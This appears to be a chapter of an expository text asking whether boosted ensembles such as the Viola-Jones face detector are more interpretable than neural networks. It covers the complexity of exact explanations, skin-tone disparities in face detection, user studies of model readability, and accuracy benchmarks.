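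Even in sparse networks, most individual connections lack a simple explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one connection strength at a time to zero and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the connection matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To pass, a rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the connection's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of all positions. Restoring the connection only where the rule didn't apply had to recover no more than a quarter of the effect.

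In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the nonzero connections had a short rule that passed reliably, and in a second sparse model 9.6 percent did. In two ordinary networks, 1.5 and 0.4 percent did. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but even in the best case about 85 percent of the connections have no such rule. Some of these connections hardly affect the model. Of the connections with the largest effects, about a quarter had a rule that passed.

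### What the other side says about effort and coverage

People who prefer boosted ensembles can accept all these findings and still object that they took a lot of work. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain each circuit by hand, and they had chosen three that looked simple. *The Story So Far* estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into this kind of research. When a boosted ensemble finishes training, the program prints every stump's feature, threshold and voting weight.

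AI agents now do much of the work on networks, so the cost of studying each neuron is falling, but coverage is still partial. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85 percent of the neurons would have none. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, Cammarata's figure of 2 to 4 percent of poles not yet understood would amount to 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

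Some researchers have also moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year, it has turned to work that affects safety sooner, such as detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey gives the urgency of this work as one reason, so the change does not prove that a complete explanation is impossible, but fewer people are now working on one.

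As supporters of networks can point out, a file of connection strengths is a complete list too. But an entry in that file can't usually be read as a fact about the input by itself, whereas every stump is a condition on a named or at least precisely located feature. This advantage is modest for the face detector, because most of its 6,060 conditions have no obvious meaning. It is much greater for an additive model like the one for pneumonia, because a doctor can check every graph for dangerous patterns. If researchers have read only part of a network, such a pattern could be in the rest.

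## Can a boosted ensemble's decisions be explained exactly?

A complete list of votes is a faithful explanation, but it may have thousands of items, and keeping only the heaviest votes can remove the ones that mattered. The case for calling boosted ensembles interpretable would be stronger if the full set of votes yielded explanations that were both short and guaranteed to be correct. Computer scientists have defined such explanations precisely and worked out how hard they are to find.

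### Three questions about one decision

Suppose a bank approves loans with five boosted stumps. Two of them test income, one with a low threshold (voting weight 0.7) and one with a high threshold (0.5). The other three test for missed payments (0.6), years in the current job (0.4) and savings (0.3). One applicant fails only the test with the high income threshold.

| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest possible contribution | Possible drop |
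| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +0.2 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| Missed payments | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Years in job | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Savings | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to +1.5, so the bank approves the loan. One can now ask three questions:

1. Is a given set of features a sufficient reason? It is if holding those features at their values fixes the decision, whatever the others are. Income and missed payments pass this test, because they contribute 0.8 together and the other two features can subtract at most 0.7. Missed payments and years in the job fail it, because the other two could bring the score down to −0.5.
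2. What is the smallest sufficient reason? Here it is income and missed payments, since no single feature and no other pair is enough.
3. What is the smallest change that flips the decision? Even the worst possible income would leave the score at +0.1, so it takes two features, such as income and savings.

Income contributes the least to this approval, so it would come last in a list sorted by contribution. It still belongs to the smallest sufficient reason because changing it could lower the ensemble's score more than changing any other feature.

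A sufficient reason can also have no redundant features and still not be the shortest one. Suppose an applicant's values for missed payments, years in the job and savings together guarantee approval, and dropping any of the three breaks the guarantee. A different set of only two features might still guarantee approval. Most software looks for reasons without redundant features, which are easier to find than the shortest ones.

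*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the predicted class. With income and missed payments fixed, the applicant's score could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5. The guarantee must also hold for combinations of the other features that no real applicant has, which can make a reason longer than necessary. Some researchers therefore let the other features vary only a little from their current values.

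### How hard the questions are

Four features give 16 sets to try, but 100 features give more than 10³⁰, so answering the questions is practical only if there is a shortcut. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem counts as easy if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square.

The third question belongs to a class called NP, where a "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence. For example, showing the changed application proves that changing two features can flip a decision. The first question belongs to coNP, where a "no" can be checked quickly, because a single counterexample proves that a set is not a sufficient reason. The second question, whether a small sufficient reason exists, belongs to a class called Σ₂. Someone who guessed the right set would still have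 to answer the first question about it. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves them quickly in every case.

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of model on these questions. Their linear models are perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

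| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One decision tree | easy | NP-complete | easy |
| One linear model | easy | easy | easy |
| Vote of many trees or many linear models | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete | NP-complete |

Voting therefore makes trees much harder to explain, and it puts them in the same complexity classes as neural networks. (A vote of networks is no harder to explain than one network, because a program can quickly rewrite it as a single larger network.) By this measure, a boosted ensemble of trees has no general advantage over a deep network.

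The proof uses the fact that a vote of small trees can reproduce any rule of the form "reject if A and B are true, or C and D, or E and F". Questions about such rules are hard to answer when there are many pairs or larger groups. For the rule above, each pair gets one small tree that votes "reject" if both conditions hold and "approve" otherwise. Two more trees always vote "reject", so a single true pair is enough for a majority of three votes out of five.

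Exact explanation is easier when an ensemble has few trees, but making the trees small does not remove the difficulty in general. Every input reaches one end point in each tree, so three trees with eight end points each have at most 512 combinations. A hundred such trees could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With a fixed number of trees, the first and third questions become easy again, although finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard even for one tree.

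With linear models, two are enough to make the first and third questions hard. Suppose each yes-or-no feature determines whether a particular large number is included in a sum. One model votes "yes" if the sum is above a million, the other votes "yes" if it is below, and the ensemble outputs "yes" if either model does. The ensemble then outputs "no" only if the included numbers add up to exactly a million. Determining whether any selection of the numbers does so is a standard hard problem called subset sum.

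### Stumps on named features

Bassan and colleagues advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Stumps, the shallowest trees, are an exception because the hardness result for small trees applies only to trees of at least some fixed size, and the construction above needs trees that combine features, which stumps cannot do.

This follows from the definitions in their paper, although they do not discuss stumps separately. They use yes-or-no features, and a stump on such a feature adds its voting weight for one answer and subtracts it for the other. A weighted vote of stumps is therefore a single linear model, and all three questions are easy for linear models.

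For numerical features, one first merges the stumps on each feature into a curve and finds the curve's lowest point. The possible drop is the distance from the current contribution to that point. (For a rejected applicant, one would use the highest point and the possible rise instead.) The three answers are then a matter of adding and sorting:

- A set is a sufficient reason if the drops of all the features outside it add up to less than the score.
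- To find the smallest sufficient reason, hold features fixed in order, starting with the largest drop, until the remaining drops add up to less than the score.
- To find the smallest change, change features in the same order until their drops add up to more than the score.

With only income held fixed, the other features can lower the loan's score of 1.5 by 2.6, enough to change the decision. With missed payments held fixed too, they can lower it by only 1.4, so the decision stands. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues proved in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) that this kind of sorting always finds a smallest sufficient reason for an additive score. Their method also works for boosted naive Bayes, because its rounds merge into one number per feature value. In their example, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young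 from whether the person likes each of four stations, and two of the answers are enough to determine the prediction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, used sorting to find the fewest features that can flip a vote of stumps. They also showed that the smallest change is hard to find when it is measured by the total distance the features move, such as straight-line distance. Features then differ in how far they must move to cross a threshold and in how much that lowers the score, so choosing the best combination is like packing a bag with a weight limit. The problem becomes easy again when the limit on movement applies to each feature separately, and *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives an exact method for that case. Finding the easiest way for a rejected applicant to get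 approved may therefore be harder than finding the fewest things the applicant would have to change.

Explainable boosting machines usually include some pairs of features, so they do not fit this method exactly. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied the corresponding neural networks, which add up terms that each depend on a few features. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as it is for a general network once terms can combine some fixed number of features. The theorem doesn't establish whether pairs are enough. But the problem becomes manageable if the combinations overlap little, and a model like the one for pneumonia, with 10 pairs among 46 features, may well meet that condition.

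Neural networks can also be easy to explain if their designers keep the features separate. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) used sorting to find smallest sufficient reasons in neural additive models. They let the features outside each reason vary only within a limited range. On breast cancer data, the reasons averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds each to find. The usual method, which tries to drop features one at a time in a fixed order, left 16.6 features and took 635 seconds. On a set of credit records, sorting gave 5.6 features instead of 15.6 but took about twice as long.

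Boosted stumps still have one advantage over these networks, because a curve made of stumps has a limited number of steps, so a program can check every one and find the lowest point exactly. People usually read a neural curve from a plot of sampled points, which can miss a narrow dip. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues used 1,000 evenly spaced samples instead of an exact check, only 31 percent of the resulting explanations on one data set and 25 percent on another were actually sufficient.

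### The face detector at the level of pixels

The Viola-Jones detector also consists of stumps, but each stump is a linear model of the pixels in a normalised window. Each stage is therefore a vote of linear models, and such votes are hard to explain in general.

This derivation needs two qualifications. First, the result for two linear models does not show that the two-feature first stage is hard to explain exactly, because subset sum is hard only with very large numbers. The relevant result is for votes of many models, and its proof uses strengths of 1, −1 and 0, as the detector does. Second, the models in that proof can pick out any scattered inputs, whereas a rectangle feature has to cover adjacent blocks of pixels. The later stages belong to a kind of model that is hard to explain exactly in general, but the proof does not show whether rectangle patterns make the task easier.

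Explaining a stage in terms of votes instead of pixels avoids the difficulty. This approach assumes that each stump could vote either way regardless of the others, even if no image could produce that combination of votes. The resulting reasons are correct but may be longer than necessary. Refaeli and colleagues use a similar shortcut, which allows a feature shared by several terms of a model to have a different value in each term.

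For the 200-feature classifier, suppose again that ten stumps have an error of 0.2 and the other 190 an error of 0.45. Even if all 200 voted "face", it would take at least 71 of those votes to guarantee the decision, ten from the more accurate stumps and 61 from the others. An explanation listing these 71 votes would be much shorter than one listing all 200, but much longer than one that mentions only the eyes and cheeks.

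### What solvers can do with real models

Complexity results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows, and a particular ensemble may be much easier to explain. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a person can check by hand. Six boosted trees classify an iris flower as one of three species from four measurements. For a flower with petals 1.4 centimetres long, the petal length alone guarantees the answer "setosa". It fixes the scores for setosa at 0.723 and virginica at −0.416, and the score for versicolor cannot exceed 0.641 whatever the other three measurements are.

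For larger ensembles, a program translates the trees into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, which searches for a counterexample. The program starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. If the solver proves that no other class can win, the feature stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again. None of the features left fixed at the end is redundant, but how many remain depends on the order in which the program frees them. In the loan example, freeing income first leads to the reason with three features, while freeing savings and then years in the job leads to the one with two.

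Solvers work well on many moderately sized models. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports that exact explanations of boosted trees generally took about as long to compute as explanations from LIME and Anchor, two popular approximate methods. It also reports that some restricted explanations took far less computation for boosted trees than for neural networks. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) tested random forests of 100 trees, each 3 to 10 levels deep, on a laptop, and the slowest run took less than two and a half minutes. These forests are not boosted, but explaining them poses the same kind of problem.

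Decisions about images are much harder to explain exactly. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) tested boosted trees on pictures of handwritten digits, using a method from *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022). Each explanation took more than 3,000 seconds on average. Each picture has 784 pixels, and the solver may have to rule out nine other digits for each pixel, so one explanation can require up to 7,056 searches. Replacing the trees with about 20,000 boosted rules and using a faster method reduced the average to about 1,000 seconds for the more accurate models and 25 seconds for the less accurate ones.

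These times are for finding reasons without redundancy. Finding the smallest reasons takes much longer, as *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) found for neural networks. Programs can also explain small networks exactly, but Bassan, Elboher and colleagues write that the solvers this requires do not yet scale to the most advanced networks. So boosted trees seem to have a practical advantage over networks that the complexity classes do not show, at least on tabular data.

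An explanation that is quick to compute may still be useless to a person. Bassan and colleagues define interpretability as how efficiently a computer can produce explanations, which they distinguish from human understanding. By their definition, a vote of 1,001 equally weighted stumps, each on a different yes-or-no feature, is about as easy to interpret as a model can be. But the smallest sufficient reason for any of its decisions contains 501 features, which few people would read.

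### Making the ensemble itself shorter

If the explanations are too long, one can try to shrink the model. Nock (2002), in *Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity*, mentions ensembles as large as the data used to train them, and asks why anyone would use such a model instead of looking up similar cases in the data. However, Nock proved that finding the smallest weighted vote of decision trees that classifies all the training examples correctly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Removing trees from an existing vote to get the smallest one that still works is equally hard.

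Nock therefore proposed WIDC, which looks for a good short vote without guaranteeing the shortest. It builds a large set of rules using boosting theory, gives each rule a vote of +1, 0 or −1 on each class, and then prunes the set. A reader can see at once whether a rule counts for a class, against it or neither. In tests on 31 data sets, WIDC tended to produce small, accurate votes. But WIDC trains a new model, so its rules can't explain what an existing ensemble decided.

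Alternating decision trees, which Freund and Mason introduced in 1999, are a more compact way to write a boosted vote. Each round of boosting adds a yes-or-no test with a number for each answer, and can attach that test below an answer to an earlier one. An input follows every branch whose conditions it meets, and the sum of the numbers along those branches determines its class. Rules that begin with the same condition can share it, but the result is still a sum of rules that combine features, so it can reproduce the "A and B, or C and D" rules that make votes of trees hard to explain. Nock adds that business users of ordinary decision trees disliked having every rule start with the same feature, and suspects that they may dislike alternating trees for a similar reason.

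The remaining option is to convert the ensemble into one decision tree that makes exactly the same decisions. This is always possible, and each decision then follows a single path. The three-stump spam filter becomes a tree with six end points, because the third test matters only if the first two disagree. But the tree grows quickly as stumps are added. For 21 equally weighted stumps on different yes-or-no features, the smallest equivalent tree has 705,432 end points. The tree also doesn't shorten the explanations of single decisions, because its paths are 11 to 21 questions long, while the original vote always has a sufficient reason of 11 features.

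## Does reading the classifiers predict what the model will do?

An exact explanation covers one decision, but people usually also want a readable model to help them predict what it will do with new inputs and notice when it is wrong. If the classifiers with the largest weights show how an ensemble reaches its decisions, people who have read them should be better at both.

### Failures of the face detector

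Viola and Jones report that their detector usually misses a face if the eyes are covered but usually finds one if the mouth is covered. A reader of the two features in the first stage could have predicted both results, because covering the eyes hides the dark areas that both features measure, and neither feature includes the mouth. However, Viola and Jones give no counts and present these results as things they noticed while looking at test images.

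The two features are less useful for predicting how the detector handles tilted and turned heads. It finds faces that lean up to about 15 degrees to one side or turn up to about 45 degrees towards profile. It makes sense that turning does less harm, because the eyes of a turned head are still above the cheeks, while a tilt moves one eye down towards where a cheek would normally be. But nobody could have worked out the 15-degree limit from the two features. If the eyes are ten pixels apart in the 24-pixel window, a 15-degree tilt moves each eye up or down by only about 1.3 pixels, which the large eye-and-cheek feature should tolerate. The limit probably depends on the thousands of other features and on the training faces, which were all roughly upright.

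The two features in the first stage are almost no help in predicting false alarms, because about half of all non-face windows pass that stage. At one setting, the detector finds 91.4 percent of the faces in the test set and also marks 50 non-faces as faces. A stricter setting reduces the false alarms to 10 but finds only 76.1 percent of the faces.

Viola and Jones also trained three detectors with different starting examples and slightly different settings. The three were about equally accurate but sometimes made different mistakes. When they accepted only the faces that at least two detectors found, the detection rate at 10 false alarms rose from 76.1 to 81.1 percent. The phrase "eyes darker than cheeks" probably fits the early features of all three, so a reader can't use it to predict which detector will be wrong about a particular window.

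### The HP webcam

In December 2009, a two-minute video showed a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer whose camera was supposed to follow the user's face. *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software* (Ferguson, 2009) describes how the picture did not move for a Black man, moved when his white colleague came into view, and seemed to stop when the Black man returned. HP replied that its technology used "standard algorithms" that compare the eyes with the upper cheek and nose, and that it believed the camera might have trouble detecting this contrast without enough light in the foreground.

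HP did not name the algorithm there or in the statement quoted in The Register's *HP probes 'racist' webcams*. The description closely matches the first two features of the Viola-Jones detector, but other detectors could make the same comparisons.

The explanation is plausible, because a detector that relies on the eyes being darker than the cheeks should miss a face where they are hardly darker. But a Viola-Jones detector divides each feature's value by the standard deviation of the brightness in the window, so dim light alone should not make it miss a face. The invented 16-pixel patch from the chapter on the detector can illustrate this. Suppose its left column is background and the rest is face, and a stump votes "face" if the cheeks minus the eyes, divided by the standard deviation, exceeds 5.

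| Change to the patch | Cheeks minus eyes | Standard deviation | Result | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | 1.98 | 7.1 | face |
| Everything half as bright | 7 | 0.99 | 7.1 | face |
| Background brighter by 3 | 14 | 2.39 | 5.9 | face |
| Background brighter by 3, face half as bright | 7 | 2.81 | 2.5 | not a face |
| Background brighter by 10 | 14 | 4.80 | 2.9 | not a face |

Halving every brightness value leaves the stump's vote unchanged. A much brighter background raises the standard deviation of the whole window, which changes the vote even though the eyes and cheeks stay the same. With a slightly brighter background, the stump accepts the lighter face and rejects the darker one.

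This may be why the detector sometimes fails in strong backlight, a problem Viola and Jones noticed. They also have some evidence about the cause, because the detector found more backlit faces when they used a contrast correction that ignores extreme values. That correction was too slow for regular use. Someone who knew only that the detector compares eyes with cheeks would probably not have thought of the background. All the stumps share the contrast correction, so it doesn't appear in a list of the top features.

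Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged* reports an informal test of HP's explanation on three colleagues. With the camera's backlight correction at its highest setting, an HP notebook tracked all three. With the correction off, it lost the one Black colleague but still tracked the other two. Laptop Mag concluded that the cause was lighting, not race. But the lighting was the same for everyone, so the test suggests that lighting and skin tone matter in combination. The test also can't show that the eyes and cheeks were the problem, because the correction changed the whole picture. A camera may lose detail in dark areas before any detector receives the image.

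### Detection rates by skin tone

In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers each use two kiosks that photograph travellers' faces. Both kiosks were already in limited use. One, with an undisclosed detector, failed to get a usable picture of 2 people. The other, which used OpenCV's Viola-Jones-type boosted cascades, failed to get one of 44.

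To find out whether the detector was to blame, Cook and colleagues ran three free detectors on the better kiosk's photographs and on posed photographs of the same people. They had measured each person's skin lightness with an instrument, and estimated how often each detector would miss the lightest and darkest faces with other factors held constant. The figures below are percentages of faces missed.

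| Detector | Kiosk photographs | Posed photographs | Lightest skin (kiosk, estimated) | Darkest skin (kiosk, estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCV's boosted cascade | 8.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 24.34 |
| Dlib's linear detector | 4.02 | 0 | 0.32 | 5.91 |
| Deep neural network | 0 | 0 | too few failures | too few failures |

The estimate of 24.34 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. The network's perfect result on 622 kiosk photographs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5 percent. The detector from Dlib, another software library, is neither boosted nor deep, since it applies a single linear model to the directions of edges in the image. It also did worse on darker skin, so the problem is not specific to boosting.

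The boosted cascade also missed about 12 percent of people with glasses and 7 percent of people with head coverings, compared with 2 percent of people with neither, again with other factors held constant. Someone who had read the two famous features might have suspected glasses would be a problem, but head coverings are less obvious, because neither feature includes the top of the head. Viola and Jones write that their training windows were large enough to include the hairline, which presumably made the detector more accurate. OpenCV's cascade was trained separately, but its later features may well use the hairline too.

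The posed photographs had a grey background, and the people in them faced the camera without glasses or hats. The cascade missed only two of these faces. This fits the idea that a bright background causes the cascade to miss faces, but the pose and lighting differed as well.

People have suggested several causes for the gap between lighter and darker skin. Cook and colleagues think it probably comes from the way skin tone interacts with the camera's optics. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* suggests that the training images mostly showed lighter-skinned people. HP's explanation, the contrast between eyes and cheeks, also remains possible. None of these accounts reports which stages or features rejected the missed faces. A cascade's structure is readable enough that someone could easily look this up and see whether the eye-and-cheek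 comparison was responsible, but nobody seems to have done so in these cases.

An earlier test gave a less clear pattern. Rudinskaya and Paringer (2020), in *Face detection accuracy study based on race and gender factor*, ran OpenCV's cascades on 600 photographs, 100 each of Black, white and Asian men and women. One cascade was correct for 62 of the Black men and for 80 to 87 people in every other group. The cascade that Cook and colleagues later used was correct for 53 Black men but 68 Black women, more than for white women (58) or white men (60). These figures are hard to interpret because the test counted both missed faces and false alarms (extra boxes on a photograph) as errors. Rudinskaya and Paringer also blame the training images, but did not examine them.

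Newer detectors still have gaps of this kind. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) reports that every detector it tested was less accurate on darker skin than on lighter skin when noise was added to the photographs. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) found an error of 8.5 percent for lighter skin and 9.7 percent for darker skin on distorted images, and dim light made errors more frequent for both groups. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) found that the accuracy of several networks varied between demographic groups, and that dimly lit faces and profiles were harder to find. In *FACET* (2023), a network that finds whole people was also less precise on darker skin, by more than 4 points on one measure. These gaps look smaller than the one Cook and colleagues found for the boosted cascade, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

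Researchers found all of these gaps, in both cascades and networks, by testing the detectors on varied groups of people, not by reading the classifiers. Cook and colleagues add that ordinary tests could easily have missed the cascade's problem if the photographs were posed or most of the people in them had light skin.

### Visible models and apartment prices

The detector's failures show what a careful reader could have predicted. The three experiments below examine the predictions people actually make, but none compares a boosted ensemble with a deep network, so they test the claim's assumptions more than the claim itself.

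In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. Some participants saw these amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight. All versions predicted the same price in nearly every case, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

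The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who could see inside the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, which supports the idea that a small, visible model is easier to predict. But they followed their model no more closely than participants given an eight-feature model they could not see inside, even though most participants would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

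Seeing inside the model also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the price per bathroom gave estimates closer to the model's than those who could not.

A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. In a third, with 1,000 people, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the visible version no longer did harm. In a fourth, with 800 people, the harm returned, but it largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

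In the first two experiments, people were worst at predicting what the model would do when they could see all eight of its features, and did better with models whose workings were hidden. The participants were not experts, and the models were linear regressions, not boosted ensembles. But if eight visible weights are already too many for most people, a list of 200 voting weights is unlikely to help them.

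### Readable models against a random forest

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared two readable models with an opaque one. They ran one study with 168 people who worked in education and another with 168 who worked in real estate. Participants saw the details of a student or a house and predicted the model's answer, such as whether the student would fail. The readable models were a decision tree, shown with a diagram, and a linear regression, shown with its formula. The opaque model was a random forest, and some participants also received SHAP values for its decisions.

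On average, people were most successful at predicting the forest, and they rated the readable models as more confusing. They predicted best with SHAP values in the housing study but without them in the education study.

These results don't show that people understood the forest. All participants saw a ranking of the model's most important features and knew the field, so many could probably guess the answer from common sense. Each person also predicted only one decision per model. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can know what a model does without knowing how it works, as they do with a television. If so, a short list of important features might be enough to predict many of a boosted ensemble's decisions, but the same might be true of a network.

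In another task, participants did worst with the decision tree when asked to name the model's most important feature. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram, although the ranking they had received listed a different one first. The popular advice to read the heaviest classifiers could mislead readers in a similar way. But some participants misunderstood the question and named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house.

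### Data scientists and boosted models

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) used two boosted ensembles: an explainable boosting machine and an ordinary ensemble of boosted trees with SHAP values. Each got about 90 percent of test cases right when predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the ages of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Eleven data scientists then explored one of the two models and answered questions about it. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed the false ages. One participant saw that age 38 had the largest effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nevertheless rated their understanding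 of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages were as visible in the charts as the asthma pattern was in the pneumonia model. But no expert knowledge contradicted them, so a reader had to ask why people aged 38 would earn so much more than people aged 37.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used the explainable boosting machine read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP values, were more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding. This is direct evidence that some boosted ensembles are easier to read than others. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites the survey in support of additive models, along with a study of doctors and another study in which users discovered more patterns with an additive model than with a decision tree.

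About half of the people in the survey received charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, and the drop was larger with the explainable boosting machine. But they were about as willing as the others to deploy the model. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not. Many trusted their general experience or took the charts at face value, and some made up stories to explain what they saw. One participant thought the model was correct to give widowed people a higher chance of a large income, reasoning that they were likely to have inherited money.

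*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) still describes explainable boosting machines as "fully interpretable to human users". It also examines which of many equally accurate machines best suits a particular user. The survey suggests that the best choice depends partly on what the user is trying to do, since people who could read a chart correctly often failed to question it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues learned more from their visible model than their participants did. They could see from the model's numbers that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment with three bathrooms. They write that finding such a weakness in a hidden model would have been harder. They were looking for a weakness, however, and had at most eight numbers to read. Someone looking for weaknesses in the face detector could have read its first two features and thought of testing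 it on covered eyes, and perhaps on faces whose eyes are only slightly darker than their cheeks. But those two features would have given no reason to test it on people wearing headscarves.

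## Does the advantage survive at equal accuracy?

A readable model can replace a network only if it does the same job about as well. Face detection allows a comparison, because a boosted cascade and a neural network were tested on the same photographs with similar results.

### Two early face detectors

Rowley, Baluja and Kanade developed their neural network detector in the 1990s. Viola and Jones compared their cascade with it on the test set of 130 photographs containing 507 faces. The table gives the percentage of faces found at each number of false detections. The third column is for the three cascades that vote on each face.

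| False detections | Viola-Jones | Three Viola-Jones detectors | Rowley network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 76.1 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| 31 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
| 95 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 89.2 |
| 167 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| 422 | 94.1 | not reported | 89.9 |

At 10 false detections, the network found about 36 more faces than the single cascade. At 31 false detections, the cascade found about 12 more than the network, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

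The comparison is loose because the single cascade's figures come from one detector at different settings, while the network's come from several versions of Rowley's design. No single network achieved all the results in the last column, which is why the detection rate there can fall from 90.1 to 89.9 percent while the number of false detections rises.

Still, the two approaches were about equally accurate, so whatever made the cascade easier to read did not reduce its accuracy much at the time. We don't know how much easier it was to read, because nobody seems to have tested whether people understood one detector better than the other. Such a test would have to use the whole cascade, because the cascade needs all 6,060 features to reach the accuracy in the table.

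The cascade had a clearer advantage in speed, running about 15 times faster than Rowley's fastest version. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), even a small network was slow on 1996 computers when it had to examine every position and size, while the cascade could run live on the digital cameras of the 2000s.

### How networks overtook the cascade

The 130 photographs show faces from the front. Later tests used everyday photographs with turned, partly hidden and badly lit faces, and the original cascade did much worse on them. One of these tests, FDDB, has 5,171 faces in 2,845 photographs. *A Fast and Accurate Unconstrained Face Detector* (2014) reports that a Viola-Jones detector found 10.0 percent of the faces at 10 false detections and 32.6 percent at 100. Both limits are stricter than 10 false detections on the older test, because even 100 on FDDB is only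 one per 28 photographs, compared with one per 13 on the older test. But a newer boosted detector found 80.8 percent of the FDDB faces at 100 false detections, so boosting was not the main problem.

Networks moved ahead around 2015. In *A Convolutional Neural Network Cascade for Face Detection*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2015) presented a detector that beat the best earlier results on the main measure of the FDDB test, including those of several boosted detectors. They kept the cascade but built its stages from neural networks. The first network takes windows shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels and, together with a second network that adjusts the window's position, removes 92.7 percent of windows. The detector processed 14 images per second on one processor core, which Li and colleagues describe as comparable to classical boosted cascades.

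Like the Viola-Jones cascade, this detector rejects most windows after very little computation. But its first layer has 16 filters with 27 connection strengths each, and nobody designed them to compare named parts of a face. The short explanations of early rejections in the Viola-Jones detector therefore depend on its rectangle features as well as its cascade.

*WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced a larger test, with 393,703 faces in 32,203 photographs. About half of the faces are only 10 to 50 pixels tall. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a report for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, collected results on the test's easy, medium and hard subsets. The scores are average precision, which combines the share of faces found with the share of detections that are correct. A perfect detector would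 score 100.

| Detector | Year | Type | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viola-Jones | 2001 | boosted cascade | 41.2 | 33.3 | 13.7 |
| HeadHunter | 2014 | boosted ensembles | 71.2 | 58.4 | 24.9 |
| MTCNN | 2016 | cascade of networks | 84.8 | 82.5 | 59.8 |
| RetinaFace | 2019 | network | 96.9 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| MogFace | 2021 | network | 97.7 | 96.9 | 93.8 |

Differences in training probably explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues tested the Viola-Jones detector and three others without retraining them on the new photographs. But retraining one of the other three, also a boosted detector, improved its average precision by only about 5 points, far less than the gap between Viola-Jones and the recent networks.

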